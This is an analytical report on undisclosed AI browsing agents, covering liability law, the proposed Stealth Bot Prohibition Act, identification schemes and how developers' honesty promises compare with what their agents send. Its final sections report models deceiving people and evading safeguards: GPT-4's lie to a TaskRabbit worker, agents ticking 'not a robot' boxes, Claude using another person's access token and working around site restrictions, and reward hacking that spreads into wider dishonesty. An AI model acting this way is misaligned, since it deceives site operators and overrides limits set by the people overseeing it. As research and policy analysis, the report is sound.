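| Agent's developer | What the agent saw and did | The hotel doesn't know which developer to ask |
| Supplier of a rented browser | Which developer rented the browser | It may keep its customers confidential |
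| Model's provider | What the model read and wrote | The hotel doesn't know which model the agent used |

If the agent had only read pages, the hotel would have no name and could trace the visit only to a network address. A rented cloud browser adds another company to the chain. In Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity, the two companies disagreed about which customer of Browserbase, a cloud browser provider, had sent the traffic.

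The model's provider is the hardest of these companies to hold responsible. Its model may have wrongly kept trying, but the browser software normally sets the user-agent string. Some companies, such as OpenAI with Atlas, supply both the model and the browser. A Web Bot Auth signature would have identified the developer in the hotel's log from the start.

### The customer's liability after the Ninth Circuit ruling

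In Amazon's case, the Ninth Circuit held that a customer who sends a local agent to a shop is probably the only one who accesses the shop's computers. By that reasoning, any CFAA claim over the bookings would be against the hotel's guest. But the guest did not choose how the agent identified itself, and would have had to inspect the browser's requests to learn how it did.

On the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) compares the ruling with Robert Morris's conviction under the CFAA for a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. Morris wrote and released the program alone, whereas an agent's developer can point to a customer who gave the order.

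The customer would still have a good defence. The CFAA punishes intentional access, and someone who doesn't know that a hotel refuses agents didn't really intend to break in. Masnick describes similar reasoning about incidents that became public in July 2026, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The general view was that neither company had violated the CFAA, partly because no human had decided to break in.

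A website might therefore have no claim under the CFAA's access provision against either the customer or the developer, even if the developer deliberately made the agent look like a person. The customer accesses the site but intends nothing unauthorised, and the developer does not access the site. This outcome is not certain, because the court was reviewing a temporary order about one product and might treat a cloud agent differently.

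Contract law is a greater risk for the customer, because someone can generally breach a contract without intending to. This is true of a site's terms, such as Amazon's, and of a vendor's, such as Driftstack's.

### What the House bill prohibits

Representatives Laurel Lee and Gus Bilirakis, both Florida Republicans, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (H.R. 9915) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The News/Media Alliance wrote the bill, according to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*.

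The bill defines a bot as software that "retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes, or otherwise accesses" a website. Its examples include crawlers, fetchers and AI agents, but also "client" and "user agent", technical terms for any program that requests web pages. Read literally, the definition covers Chrome even when a person is using it.

Under the bill, a *stealth bot* is a bot that does not disclose its identity and purpose beforehand. A bot qualifies if it lacks a "valid and accurate user-agent string", or if it does not disclose its purpose and how the page's content will be used. The bill's examples of uses include search indexing, training a model and retrieving text for a model's answer. The bot must disclose its purpose when it requests access, in a format the site operator can read, so a general notice on the developer's website would probably not be enough.

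There is no standard way to disclose all this. The law firm ZwillGen warns that a similar bill in New York requires more detail than a user-agent string may be able to hold. The U.S. House bill allows other formats for stating the purpose. But a House draft dated 17 July, six days before the bill was introduced, states that nothing in it authorises the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue regulations, so the FTC could not set a standard format. Confusingly, the same draft lets states enforce "a regulation promulgated under" the bill.

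The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would not make sending out a stealth bot illegal in itself. The lawyer Brown (2026) points out in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* that the bill contains two prohibitions, which apply under different conditions.

| | Harmful stealth bots | Bots posing as people |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Anyone who deploys a stealth bot, directs one or causes its deployment | Anyone who misrepresents, conceals or obscures what the bot is |
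| Intent | Not mentioned | The person must intend the bot to appear human |
| Harm to the site | The access must be reasonably likely to damage, impair or burden it | Not required |
| Generative AI | Not required | The disguise must be for use in connection with it |

The ban on harmful stealth bots would also apply to companies that pay others to collect pages for them. Brown argues that such a company would have to ask how its supplier collected the data, not just whether the sources were publicly available. Reddit alleges that Perplexity chose the searches SerpApi ran on Google. If the searches were likely to burden Google, Perplexity would have trouble defending such an arrangement under this bill by saying it was only a customer.

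### A local shopping agent under the bill

If an AI browser's agent buys a phone charger from a large online shop while sending Chrome's user-agent string, the agent is a bot. It is also a stealth bot because it does not identify itself.

The bill protects a site's commercial operation as well as its technical operation. One order puts hardly any load on the shop's servers, but a shop that sells advertising could argue that the agent burdens its business by skipping sponsored listings. The bill does not specify how serious a burden must be, or whether a court should consider one visit or every visit by the same product. If lost advertising counts, nearly any undeclared agent in such a shop could break the law.

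The developer arguably causes the agent's deployment by supplying it, even if its servers never contact the shop. That could avoid the question on which Amazon lost its injunction, although the Ninth Circuit gave little weight to the word "causing" in California's law. The customer plainly *directs* the agent by telling it to buy a charger. This prohibition doesn't require the customer to know that the agent is undeclared, so customers could be liable for a user-agent string they had never seen. The FTC would be more likely to pursue the developer, but the bill doesn't require it to.

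The ban on posing as a person fits the case better, because it applies to whoever chose the agent's appearance. The FTC would have to prove that the developer meant the agent to look human. An unchanged Chromium user-agent string would be weak evidence of that intent, while an advertisement promising that websites will see a person would be strong evidence. The ban therefore clearly covers disguised agents, but it covers other undeclared agents only if the developer meant them to pass for people.

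The bill does not require websites to admit agents that identify themselves, so a shop may still turn away an agent whose developer complies by naming it. The bill would therefore remove much of the reward for hiding an agent, but it would not reward developers for disclosing one.

### Enforcement and the size of the penalty

A shop or publisher could not sue under the House bill. The FTC could seek a court order or a civil penalty of up to $53,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation. State attorneys general could also sue, including for damages on behalf of their residents, but not while a federal case against the same defendant over the same violation was in progress. They would have six years from the violation to bring a case. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment and would leave other federal and state laws in place.

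The bill does not define what counts as one violation, so the maximum penalty depends on how a court counts them. Perplexity admitted to making fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase. If a court treated 45,000 undeclared requests as separate violations, the maximum penalty for one day would be about $2.4 billion. If it treated a whole year of requests as one violation, the maximum would be $53,000, or less than 0.04% of the $150 million in annual recurring revenue that HotHardware reported for Perplexity. A court would be unlikely to impose the larger sum, and the smaller one would be too little to deter a company with that much revenue.

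Enforcement also depends on finding the person responsible. The House bill would let the FTC use its powers to demand documents and testimony, but it first has to know which company to investigate. A site that can trace an agent only to a home broadband address could offer the FTC little help.

### The New York and Senate versions

New York's legislature passed its Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act on 5 June 2026. ZwillGen reported that it was awaiting the governor's signature in mid-October. To help find a crawler's operator, the act would let news organisations subpoena service providers, such as broadband companies, to identify suspected violators without first filing a lawsuit.

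| | House bill | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| Websites covered | Any website or online service | News sources with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York |
| Who can bring a case | The FTC and the states | New York's attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty | $53,000 per violation | $15,000 per day for each violation |
| Subpoenas for site owners | No | Yes |

If an agent runs locally, such a subpoena may identify the wrong party. A broadband company can name the household that used an IP address, but generally won't know which AI browser was running there. The news organisation would learn its reader's name but still have to ask that reader who made the agent. ZwillGen adds that the bill does not appear to restrict what the organisation may do with the name.

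On 18 November, Senators Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced a Senate bill with the same name as the House bill. In *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots*, Daly and Noble (2026) of the digital-rights group EFF write that its main requirement is that bots identify themselves, which makes it easier for sites to block bad ones. Supporters describe the House bill's main requirement in much the same way.

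The senators give a somewhat different reason for the bill. Wicker's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, presents it as protection for Americans' intellectual property. The House bill does not mention intellectual property, and its prohibitions apply whether or not the material a bot reads is copyrighted.

Neither version is close to becoming law. The House bill was still with the Committee on Energy and Commerce when Brown wrote in September, and no vote in either chamber appears to have followed by early December. Both chambers would have to pass the same wording. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

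### Why publishers want the law

The bill's supporters are well organised. Stan (2026), in *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress*, reported on their lobbying in September. News/Media Alliance announced 131 supporters on the day the Senate bill appeared, in *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026). In a letter, they asked other senators to co-sponsor it, according to Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill* (2026). The supporters listed in Office of Rep. Laurel Lee's *Rep. Laurel Lee Introduces Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* include Reddit and The New York Times, both of which are suing Perplexity.

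Their first complaint is about cost. Amelia Binder of Axel Springer, which owns Politico, told AdExchanger that a quarter of Politico's hosting costs now go to managing bots. Conan Gallaty, chairman of the Tampa Bay Times, said bots make it harder for his newspaper to serve readers. *Stop the Bad Bots*, an opinion piece in the San Saba News from the campaign for the bill, also lists libraries and web archives among those affected.

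Publishers also want to charge AI companies for content. Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, says stealth bots are "creating a reseller market" in articles that the bots' operators took without permission. A publisher can't negotiate a licence with a company it can't identify, and an AI company has less reason to buy one if a reseller will supply the same articles. The bill would give publishers a better bargaining position, even those that don't want to block bots.

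Press Gazette cites a finding by Fastly, a cloud network company that sells bot protection, that bots make up 49% of website traffic and that 99% of this bot traffic is unwanted or unverifiable. The 99% combines unwanted bots with unverifiable ones, and the bill would do nothing about an unwanted crawler that gives its true name. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how much bot traffic a disclosure requirement would stop.

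Binder thinks a bot that hides its identity is probably doing something wrong. This may well be true of most such bots on Axel Springer's sites, but there are well-known cases of people disguising automated visits in the public interest.

### The case for anonymous automated access

EFF's best examples come from journalism. The Markup, a nonprofit news site, investigated whether Amazon ranked its own brands above competitors with better reviews. The Markup's crawlers identified themselves as ordinary Firefox browsers to get the same search results as shoppers. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, used software that simulated an ordinary customer and found that Amazon steered shoppers towards more expensive products.

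An accurate user-agent string could have ruined either investigation. If Amazon had known a journalist was looking, it could have refused to send the pages or sent different ones. Brown reports that Re:Create, a copyright advocacy coalition, makes the same argument about investigations of algorithmic discrimination and of prices that vary by customer. To study whether a shop charges people in poorer districts more, a researcher needs the shop to treat the software as one of those people.

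Brown cites Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, who points out that bots were indexing pages, testing security, comparing prices and archiving websites well before the current AI boom. Many of these bots can safely identify themselves. But EFF says its Privacy Badger tool relies on anonymous crawling to find the trackers it blocks, and security researchers may need to see what a malicious site shows an unsuspecting visitor.

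Identification also lets a site exclude its critics. EFF cites Facebook, which shut down the accounts of researchers who used automated tools to study misinformation. In an article about proposed internet standards, EFF warned that site operators could gain a veto over archives and accessibility tools. Anyone can still read public pages in an ordinary browser, but large studies are impractical without automation.

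EFF is less convincing when it argues that the real problem is aggressive crawling, which sites can limit by technical means. A rate limit works well against one visitor making thousands of requests, but badly against traffic like that of xAI's fetcher, which Chen and colleagues found spread across more than a thousand networks. Rate limits also do not address publishers' worries about revenue, which EFF calls legitimate, because a publisher's loss when software reads an article in a reader's place does not depend on the speed of the requests.

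### Which prohibition the objections concern

Most of these objections are much weaker against the ban on harmful stealth bots. The Markup's crawlers would have counted as stealth bots, but an investigation that loads a modest number of pages is unlikely to burden Amazon's servers. The bill refers to harm from the way a bot accesses a site, so Amazon would need a strained reading to argue that it covers harm to its business from the resulting article. The vague phrase "commercial operation" could still worry a small newsroom that can't afford to defend itself.

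The ban on posing as a person applies even when the disguise does no harm, but it covers only disguises connected with generative AI. A traditional program that loads pages and records prices would fall outside it. If a journalist gave the same task to an AI agent, the disguise would probably break the law, even if the agent opened only a few pages. The bill has no exception for journalism or research.

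| Activity | Ban on harmful stealth bots | Ban on posing as a person |
|---|---|---|
| A journalist's ordinary program poses as a shopper | Applies only if it is likely to burden the site | Does not apply without generative AI |
| A journalist's AI agent poses as a shopper | Applies only if it is likely to burden the site | Probably applies |
| An archive's crawler gives its name but not its purpose | Applies only if it is likely to burden the site | Does not apply |
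| A private user's AI browser sends Chrome's string | Could apply if lost advertising counts as a burden | Applies if someone meant the agent to look human |

The journalism objection is therefore strong against the ban on posing as a person, and it will get stronger as newsrooms use agents for more of their research. Congress could answer it by exempting good-faith investigation, although a commercial scraper might then claim to be a researcher. The archive has a different problem, since it may not be able to list every future use of a page when saving it.

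The House bill's disclosure rules threaten private users less than the word "unmasking" suggests. The bill requires a bot to identify itself, and a string that named an AI browser's agent could satisfy that requirement without naming the customer. The duty to disclose a purpose is more troubling. If a user sends an agent to compare abortion clinics, a detailed statement of purpose could reveal this search to a site that also sees the user's home IP address. The bill's examples describe what happens to the page's content, so "answering a user's question" might be specific enough, but the text doesn't make this clear.

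The New York bill's subpoenas make it more dangerous for private users. EFF joined a group of 18 civil society organisations that asked the governor to veto it, objecting that publishers could unmask traffic "without any showing of misconduct or actual injury". ZwillGen notes that getting a subpoena involves some judicial oversight. Even so, a person could lose their anonymity before anyone had shown that their software did harm.

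### Identifiers that a site can trace after harm

A website doesn't need to know every visitor's name in order to hold someone responsible when a visit goes wrong. A car's number plate works on this principle. Other drivers can read the plate but can't look up the owner, whereas the police can after an accident. An agent could carry a similar identifier:

1. The developer creates a random code for each task and keeps a private record linking it to the customer and to the agent's actions.
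2. The agent sends the code to the website, with a signature that proves which developer issued it.
3. The website stores the code but cannot work out the customer's name from it.
4. If something goes wrong, the website reports the code to the developer or to an independent body, which looks up the record.

With such a code, the hotel could have gone directly to the developer. If the record showed that the customer asked for one room and the agent misread a slow page, the developer should arguably pay. If the customer had asked for 12 rooms, the developer could use the record to prove it. A new code for each task would also stop websites from using the code to track a customer from site to site.

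The signed request that Willison recorded from ChatGPT agent included a random value. If OpenAI kept a record of which session produced each value, a website could report the value from a request and OpenAI could find the session. But the signature would not show that OpenAI's record was complete or accurate, and a developer has an interest in blaming its customer. An independent body could keep a copy of the record so that later changes could be detected.

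These identifiers would do little to help The Markup or ProPublica, because a visible code reveals that the visitor is an agent. They also create a record that a government could demand. Someone who uses an agent to read about a banned political party would be safer without that record. Developers could reduce this risk by attaching traceable codes only when an agent books, buys or posts something, and by deleting old records on a fixed schedule.

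### Anonymous credentials

Anonymous credentials protect the user better but give the website no one to pursue. A trusted organisation, the issuer, checks an applicant once and then signs a batch of digital tokens without seeing their serial numbers, much like stamping a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper to mark the document inside. The applicant later spends a token at a website, which checks the issuer's signature and confirms that the token hasn't been used before. Even if the website and the issuer compare records, they can't tell from the token who spent it.

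This can limit harm without identifying anyone. If an issuer gave each customer three booking tokens a day and the hotel required one for each reservation, the faulty agent could have reserved only three rooms. The hotel still could not find out whose agent it was, or whether the customer or the software had made the mistake. A token also would not prove what the agent was going to do with a page.

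IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) is an early proposal for applying such methods to bots. The July draft includes a warning that it has not yet had significant security analysis, and it will expire on 20 January 2027 unless its writers update it. Even a sound design would not settle who issues the tokens, which matters because an issuer could refuse a small archive or an unpopular newsroom just as a website can.

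| What a website can establish | Name in the user-agent string | Signed, traceable identifier | Anonymous credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developer made the agent | Only if the name is true | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Whether the visitor has exceeded a limit | Not reliably | With the developer's help | Yes, if the issuer limits tokens |
| Who the customer was, after harm | No | With the record-holder's help | No |
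| Whether the agent's stated purpose is true | No | Partly, from the developer's record | No |

An agent that showed only an anonymous credential would still be a stealth bot under the House bill, because it would not disclose its identity. A traceable identifier could satisfy the identity requirement if the agent also sent an accurate user-agent string, but the agent would have to state its purpose separately. The bill would thus leave little room for software that is anonymous but limited in what it can do, which would best suit many of the researchers and private users EFF wants to protect.

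## Honesty commitments of AI developers compared with what their agents tell websites

US federal law does not yet require AI agents to identify themselves to websites, so site operators depend mainly on developers' promises. Developers have made many promises about honesty, but most concern how their models talk to people. Their promises about websites are in separate documents, which mainly cover crawlers and fetchers.

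### Three kinds of honesty

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table at a restaurant whose website blocks bots. The model reports to the user, the browser sends the website a description of itself, and the developer tells the public how its agents behave. Any one of these statements can be false while the other two are true.

| Source | Audience | Who controls it | Example of dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
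| The model's words | The user, or anyone else the model writes to | The people who train and instruct the model | It reports a booking that failed |
| The product's requests | The restaurant's website | The engineers who build the browser | It passes for a person's browser so that a block fails |
| The company's statements | The public | The company's managers | It promises that its agents respect blocks when they don't |

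The browser software adds the user-agent string to each request, so the model normally neither writes nor sees it. A developer could therefore train a model never to lie and still sell it inside a browser that misleads every site it visits. For example, the model could truthfully tell a user that it had booked a table at a restaurant that had tried to block bookings by bots.

A company can also be frank with the public about a product that hides its automation from websites. Browser Use advertises that sites will treat its browsers as people, so its customers know what they are buying and the product misleads only the websites.

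### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise about their models

The broadest commitment is in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. It says Claude should "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with". This covers white lies and false impressions that Claude deliberately creates with technically true statements. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid deceptive actions and not to deceive third parties on behalf of the person it is working for.

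A site operator could read this as covering web visits, because the operator is a third party and posing as a shopper is an action. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quotes a passage in which Anthropic reasons that people need to be able to trust what AIs say about themselves as well as about the world. That reasoning also fits web visits, since whether a visitor is an AI is a basic fact about it.

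The constitution describes how Claude should behave, but Claude does not choose the string that Chrome adds to a request. Claude's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, and it is hard to call that string an assertion by Claude. On this narrower reading, Anthropic would break its promise if Claude typed "I am a person" into a form, but not if the browser gave the same impression. The reading is defensible, but it leaves Anthropic free to use its software to give a false impression that it asks Claude not to give in words.

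In the October 2025 version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to mislead the user, either by making false statements or by deliberately withholding something that would change the user's understanding. This rule protects the customer using the agent, but not a restaurant whose website the agent visits.

A year later, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The definition doesn't limit this to what the model tells users, and "does" could include visiting a website. A site operator might find more support in the value of care, which includes attending to the people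 a task affects and following relevant social and professional norms. But there is no settled norm on whether an agent must identify itself, and Amazon and Perplexity are in court over that question.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The post's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. One difficult case is when a user wants a page that the site's owner has refused to give the agent, because serving the user faithfully and being honest with the site lead to different actions.

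Google and Perplexity do not appear to have published comparable documents on their models' honesty.

### Company rules for crawlers and fetchers

Promises about websites are more specific, and some have changed. Anthropic states that its three bots obey robots.txt, including Claude-User, which fetches pages for users. An October 2025 copy of its rules already included this promise and the one not to bypass CAPTCHAs on sites it crawls. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic also began recognising a general signal that sites can use to refuse AI training. A robots.txt rule that names ClaudeBot, its training crawler, takes priority over the signal.

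Anthropic warns that blocking its bots' IP addresses may not work as a lasting opt-out, because the bots then can't read robots.txt. This makes technical sense, since a site's list of addresses may go out of date. Still, refusing every connection from a bot is a clearer opt-out than a line in robots.txt, and a developer could choose to treat it as one.

OpenAI weakened its rules on 9 December 2025, when it removed its fetcher ChatGPT-User from the bots that robots.txt governs. PPC Land reports that the same edit expanded the description of ChatGPT-User to include requests from custom versions of ChatGPT and from its connections to outside services. The exemption therefore covered more kinds of traffic. Pieter Serraris, a marketing consultant, noticed the change and posted about it on LinkedIn.

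The edit kept OpenAI honest with the public, because ChatGPT-User no longer requests robots.txt and the old wording would now be false. OpenAI withdrew its promise before breaking it, which is better than breaking it outright but does little to help sites that had relied on the promise.

Some of OpenAI's wording could still mislead a careful reader. It tells advertisers that ["crawling will stop immediately"] if robots.txt disallows access. That is consistent with its other rules only if ChatGPT-User is not a crawler, but OpenAI describes ChatGPT-User on a page headed "Overview of OpenAI Crawlers".

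Perplexity and Google have less to withdraw, because neither promises that its user-triggered fetchers will obey robots.txt.

### The European code of practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its copyright chapter, signatories agree to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, and not to circumvent paywalls or other effective technical measures that protect copyrighted works. Both commitments also cover crawlers that another company runs on the signatory's behalf.

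The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so the web commitments do not bind it. Meta refused to sign, and Perplexity was not on the list.

The web commitments apply only to collecting material for training models, so they cover GPTBot and ClaudeBot but not a fetcher answering one user's question or a browser reading an article aloud. If a signatory's training crawler had read the text behind the overlay on MIT Technology Review's subscriber-only article, the signatory would have had to explain why the overlay did not count as an effective measure. OpenAI's Atlas could read the same text for a user without raising that question, as long as OpenAI did not use the text for training.

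This limit is understandable in a code about models. But it means that the only web commitments most of the large developers have signed do not cover the traffic that site operators find hardest to recognise. They would not cover xAI's undeclared fetcher even if xAI had signed the copyright chapter.

### Promises compared with practice

| Product | Relevant published rule | What websites have seen |
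|---|---|---|
| Claude-User | Obeys robots.txt | Its own name, and a request for robots.txt |
| Claude Duet's hosted browser | Anthropic explains how it identifies itself | Its own name |
| Claude for Chrome | Outside Anthropic's rules for its bots | The user's ordinary Chrome |
| ChatGPT-User | robots.txt may not apply | Its own name, and no request for robots.txt |
| ChatGPT agent | Signs its requests | Chrome's string with OpenAI's signature |
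| Atlas | OpenAI's instructions for recognising signed traffic don't cover it | Chrome's string, in December 2025 |
| Google's user-triggered fetchers | Generally ignore robots.txt | Names that Google publishes |
| Gemini's agent in Chrome | No specific promise found | No published test of its string found |
| Comet | No promise to identify its agent found | Chrome's string, in December 2025 |

On this evidence, most of these products follow their developers' rules, but those rules leave gaps. Developers say most about the products that run on the developers' own machines, and little or nothing about agents that run on the user's computer.

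Developers can easily identify their agents to websites, as Anthropic does with its newest one. *Introducing Claude Duet* (Anthropic, 2026) announced an app in which Claude works as a proactive agent, available at first to a limited group of US subscribers. Tom Loosemore, who runs a website about bin collections, tried the preview and reported in *Duet is a polite agent* (2026) that Duet adds "claude-agent" to its user-agent string when it uses its own web browser. He called this "good agentic behaviour" and urged Meta's Muse and other agents to do the same. A site operator can write a rule for that name without checking any signatures.

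Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, is one of the local agents that Wang and colleagues found websites cannot distinguish from people by IP address and user-agent string. Anthropic therefore sells one agent that identifies itself and another that does not, under the same constitution. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* introduced a third arrangement, a separate browser inside a desktop app that is kept apart from the user's own tabs and logins. No public test appears to show what that browser sends to websites.

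OpenAI makes the same distinction, signing requests from its cloud browser but not from its local one. The same commercial and technical reasons could explain both OpenAI's choice and Anthropic's.

Google makes Chrome, so an agent built into Chrome that sends Chrome's user-agent string correctly names its maker's product. A website would still not learn that software was clicking, unless Google marks the agent's requests in some other way.

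### Whether a Chrome user-agent string deceives

To deceive someone is, roughly, to deliberately make them believe something false. The developers' defence begins with the claim that a false user-agent string doesn't create such a belief. Browsers have used each other's names in these strings for thirty years, and nobody who knows that history takes them at face value. Willison noted in 2009 that Opera 10 would identify itself as version 9.80 so that pages would work on badly written websites that could not handle a two-digit version number.

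Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using Chrome's user-agent string to disguise itself, but Cloudflare's own cloud browser product sends the string of the underlying Chrome version by default in some modes. If the string were a formal declaration of identity, Cloudflare would be making a false one. The company warns site operators that the string is not a reliable way to recognise the product and directs them to other headers and its signature.

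The second part of the defence is that the developer owes the site no disclosure, just as a shopper doesn't have to announce that they are buying for a friend. For a local agent such as Claude for Chrome, the user-agent string is also true, since the agent does run in Chrome. On this view, the developer has said nothing false and has only chosen not to mention the agent, so the site operator is responsible for wrongly concluding that a person is clicking.

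The case against undeclared agents is that they give people false beliefs. Site operators write firewall rules that read the user-agent string, and developers know this, since they publish their bots' names for use in those rules. The firewall itself has no beliefs, but the person who wrote the rule does. The publisher and its advertisers may also be misled if a report later counts the same visit as a human reading the page.

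A user-agent string can be true and still be deceptive under Anthropic's standard for Claude, which counts technically true statements as deceptive when they are meant to create a false impression. Whether a string is deceptive therefore depends on the intent behind it, which compatibility explains less well than it first appears to.

Compatibility can explain why an agent's user-agent string contains the word "Chrome", but not why it omits the agent's own name. The example string that OpenAI publishes for its search crawler includes both. It copies the full string of Chrome on a Mac, down to "Safari", then adds "OAI-SearchBot" and a link. A website that checks for "Chrome" before sending a modern page will find it, and the website's operator can still see who is visiting.

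One test of a developer's intent is whether it would still leave its name out if every website welcomed agents. A developer that used Chromium's code unchanged might well do so, because nobody had thought about it. If a developer would add its name were agents welcome everywhere, it is leaving the name out only to stop site operators from acting on what they would otherwise know, which is deception by the ordinary definition even if the practice is conventional.

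The test is hard to apply from outside. Many local agents would probably have been judged innocent under it at first, but that is less likely now. After Cloudflare's report, Amazon's lawsuit and the bills in Congress and New York, every large developer must be aware that site operators want to know when a visitor is an agent. A developer that still leaves the user-agent string unchanged is choosing to keep what was once just a default, though it may have decent reasons, such as its users' privacy.

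### Disguise after a refusal

An agent that changes its appearance after a site has refused it is much harder to defend, because the refusal removes most of these excuses. Corral and colleagues accused Perplexity of this, and Perplexity denied that the traffic was its own. If the accusation is right, each of the usual defences fails in turn:

- Compatibility cannot explain the change. The site had read and understood the declared name, and the firewall refused it for being that name.
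- The developer can't say that the site never asked. The operator had asked who was there and had answered.
- Nor was there any doubt about whom the rule covered, since the operator had named the program in it.

A developer could still argue that the site had no right to refuse its agent. This may sometimes be a good argument. A shop might be blocking agents to protect its advertising, and The Markup's journalists had a sound reason to pose as shoppers when they investigated Amazon. But arguing that the deception was justified concedes that there was deception. The argument also suits a newsroom better than a company with a product to sell. The journalists could not have done their work openly, and they later published what they had done. A developer can challenge the refusal openly, in court or in the press, and meanwhile tell its user that the site has refused the agent.

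Atlas's visit to MIT Technology Review falls between the two situations. The magazine had blocked OpenAI's crawlers but not Atlas itself. OpenAI could say that the magazine had refused other programs with other purposes, and the magazine could answer that it had refused OpenAI. A site operator can't block a browser by name if the browser doesn't give one, so a developer that defends such a browser by saying no site has refused it has itself prevented such refusals.

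### What models do at CAPTCHAs and blocks

Clicking a CAPTCHA box labelled "I'm not a robot" is a plain assertion, and in many products the model itself decides whether to click it.

The best-known early case appears in the GPT-4 system card, the safety report OpenAI released with the model in March 2023. Before the release, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities, had GPT-4 try to get a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had told the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers carried out GPT-4's steps because it had no browser, but the model made up the lie itself.

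When OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, it said it had trained the agent to ask the user to take over at CAPTCHAs. In October 2025, Google introduced a Gemini model for controlling browsers and listed bypassing CAPTCHAs among the high-risk actions that developers using the model can have it refuse or confirm with the user first.

In July 2025, Ars Technica reported on screenshots of ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, ticking Cloudflare's "Verify you are human" box during a task. In its running commentary, the agent wrote that the step was necessary "to prove I'm not a bot". Cloudflare may have recognised the agent and let it through, in which case the agent deceived nobody. Even so, the commentary shows that the model treated a question about what it was as a routine step in the task.

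In the *ClawBench* tests, Claude worked on a program to solve a CAPTCHA. Anthropic's promise not to bypass CAPTCHAs did not apply, because it covers the company's crawlers, and the researchers were running their own agent. A site operator who had read the promise might not have realized that it did not cover such agents.

Developers' safety reports now describe similar conduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included tests of computer use and of "reward hacking" (earning a good score without doing the task as intended). In February 2026, the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model was sometimes too eager to finish tasks. It was asked to do something on the code-sharing site GitHub without being logged in, and it found and used another person's access token.

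The most relevant evidence is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report of 9 October on what Claude did during tests and in the company's own work. Anthropic sorted the incidents into four categories:

1. Claude exploited a basic flaw in software to run commands on a server.
2. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
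3. It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
4. It used services that shorten web addresses to get around limits in its own tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency involved. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. It left out most details, partly at the affected organisations' request, so outsiders can't tell how often Claude did these things or whether any of the sites had specifically refused automated visitors. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic afterwards cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

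The third category is the closest to the disputes over bot detection, because a demand for a fee or a token shuts out anyone who has neither. Nobody appears to have disguised Claude or told it to get past the restriction. A developer could therefore correct its user-agent strings and its agent could still find its own way around a block, so the model's training also matters.

### Whether rewarding finished tasks teaches evasion

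Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the agent's attempts at many tasks and training makes the actions that preceded high scores more likely. Suppose a finished task scores 1 and a failed one 0. An agent blocked by a website can try to get past the block, which succeeds with probability *p*, or stop and tell the user, which scores *r*. Trying scores *p* on average, so stopping is better only if *r* is greater than *p*. If the grader counts stopping at a block as a failure, *r* is 0, and trying scores higher on average whenever there is any chance of getting through.

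This is a reason to expect the behaviour, but it doesn't show that training has produced it. No published experiment appears to have compared agents trained on web tasks with and without credit for stopping at blocks. Developers generally don't publish how they grade such tasks. Anthropic's incidents fit the prediction, but a model might equally have learned persistence from human writing, or failed to understand that the restriction applied to it.

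There is better evidence on whether cheating in one setting can make a model dishonest in others. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model on real coding exercises used to develop Claude, in which it could cheat the automatic tests. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* stresses that nobody had trained or instructed it to do any of this.

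The experiment concerned code, and the researchers had deliberately given the model information about ways to cheat, so getting past a CAPTCHA might not have the same effect. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises, it still cheated, but the dishonesty largely did not spread beyond them. What the model learned seems to have depended on whether it had reason to regard its behavior as wrong. If the same holds on the web, an agent that learns to get past blocks its developer has told it to respect may be at more risk of wider dishonesty than one whose developer never mentioned them. This is a guess from one line of research, but a developer could test it.

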